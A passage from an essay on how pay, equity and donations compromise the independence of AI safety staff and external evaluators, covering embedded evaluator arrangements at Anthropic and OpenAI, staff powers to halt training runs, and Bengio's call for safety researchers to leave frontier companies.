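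A panel of three senior employees at a frontier company, each with $10 million in shares, would be no more independent than the researcher, and possibly less so if she had recently joined. At least one member should come from outside the company and own no shares in it. The earlier finding on independent boards and stock pay is some reason to think this would help.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, with longer halts needing approval from increasingly senior people and finally from the board. Toyota workers can similarly stop a production line. Objecting would then be part of the job, which ought to lower the chance of dismissal. If a run costs $10 million a day, an hour's halt costs about $400,000, so a company could tolerate several false alarms a month. She acknowledges that someone could use the power for sabotage, and suggests that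 staff could instead request a pause, which a separate team must review quickly. Where staff compete for promotion, the saboteur could be a rival inside the company as well as a spy.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Another approach is to employ safety evaluators outside the AI companies. Governments could raise the pay of public evaluators. Closing Britain's salary gap with the companies for 100 senior technical staff would cost about $25 million a year, which any large government could afford. Matching OpenAI's average stock award as well would raise the total to $175 million, and ministers would have to justify paying evaluators many times what they themselves earn. Non-profits have more freedom to set pay, and METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies.

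Outside evaluators need access to the models, however well they are paid, so two companies gave evaluators access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It also listed expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and defined independence as holding no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic evidently accepts that owning shares could bias an outsider's judgement, although its own safety staff hold many shares.

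The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the arrangement under which six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk team uses. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares this to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks.

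On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on tighter terms. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to suppress a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it separately. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A safety researcher who confides in an assessor therefore can't be sure that her warning will become public. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access.

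Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff from auditing Anthropic. METR also has few people, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of the complaint by giving Anthropic no veto. But Anthropic can still dismiss its reviewers, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and six people is a small number for a company of 5,300.

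The rating study suggests another weakness. An evaluator who spends months at a frontier company gets to know managers who could hire her for several times her present pay. Barring her from joining the company for a year after an assessment would help, but it might make recruitment harder for METR, since some people take such jobs partly for the later jobs they can lead to. The company could instead promise not to hire her, if its lawyers were satisfied that this complied with competition law on no-poach agreements.

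A company can also try to buy its evaluator, and few people could count on their colleagues to turn down billions of dollars. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

### Donations from newly rich staff

High pay at frontier companies could also fund their critics. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company matches employees' gifts of shares with its own stock. Many staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to outside evaluation, it would provide $1.12 billion, enough for METR to pay 30 staff at the top of its advertised salary range for about 110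 years.

Donations from highly paid AI staff may be the largest benefit that extreme pay could bring to safety work, but they can create a conflict of interest. METR, for example, depends on donations. An evaluator whose donors hold Anthropic shares has a stake in the share price even if it owns none, because a report that lowered the price would make its donors poorer. The donors might also be the people whose work it had criticised. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and commits to disclosing in its reports any conflicts it can't remove.

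If an evaluator sells donated shares on the day they arrive, it removes the conflict of interest from that gift but not from gifts it may receive the next year. A pledge fixed in dollars for ten years would be better, and so would a fund that pooled gifts from the staff of several companies and hid the donors' names. The evaluator could also refuse money from anyone who works at a company it assesses, which would remove the conflict most completely but would probably cost it a lot in donations.

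Moving shares into a charity doesn't solve the problem either. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna founded Coefficient Giving, one of the main funders of AI safety work. They transferred their Anthropic stake to a non-profit so as not to profit personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. The non-profit still has more to give away if the shares rise.

Giving can bias the donor too. An employee who plans to donate $10 million in company shares to malaria charities might estimate that every $5,000 saves a life. If she gave a warning that cut the share price by 10%, she would expect her donation to save 200 fewer lives. She could therefore feel that keeping quiet was right, even if she would be ashamed to do so to protect money for a house.

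### Whether safety researchers should leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, thinks safety-minded staff should stop working for frontier companies. His open letter of October 8, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He doubts that regulation will come in time. He offers his own past as a warning, saying that he wanted to keep doing work he loved, so for years he told himself that the risks were remote and that others would deal with them.

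Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. As a non-profit, it has no shareholders to answer to, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. But $200 million would cover OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million for only about 130 people for one year, so LawZero will have to rely on people who accept much less because they believe in its work.

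Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. Some safety work is also difficult to do anywhere else. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move from the funder now called Coefficient Giving to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

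The strongest objection to Bengio's letter is that it will persuade people who already doubt their employer, and a safety team needs them most. In the example of a team of ten, four members would object to a reckless release. If three of those four leave, and one in five of their replacements would object, the team will have fewer than two objectors on average. Benton reports that many safety researchers feel that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. He left anyway, for METR, where experienced staff are scarce and a single hire makes more difference.

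Resigning can also draw public attention to a warning in a way that staying can't. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's announcement, although calls for a slowdown by the companies' own chief executives added to it. Nolan thought this resignation differed from earlier ones because important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Support from colleagues who had stayed made Coxon harder to dismiss. A tenth resignation would attract much less notice than the first but would weaken a safety team just as much.

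Whether a safety researcher should stay at a lab probably depends on her job. If she can delay a release, or her findings reach people who can, she should be slow to leave. If nobody reads her reports, she loses little by leaving, and METR or a public institute may badly need her. The argument for staying is also convenient for anyone with unvested shares, though Bengio found it easy to believe something similar without having any. She could ask herself whether the argument would still convince her if all her shares had already vested.
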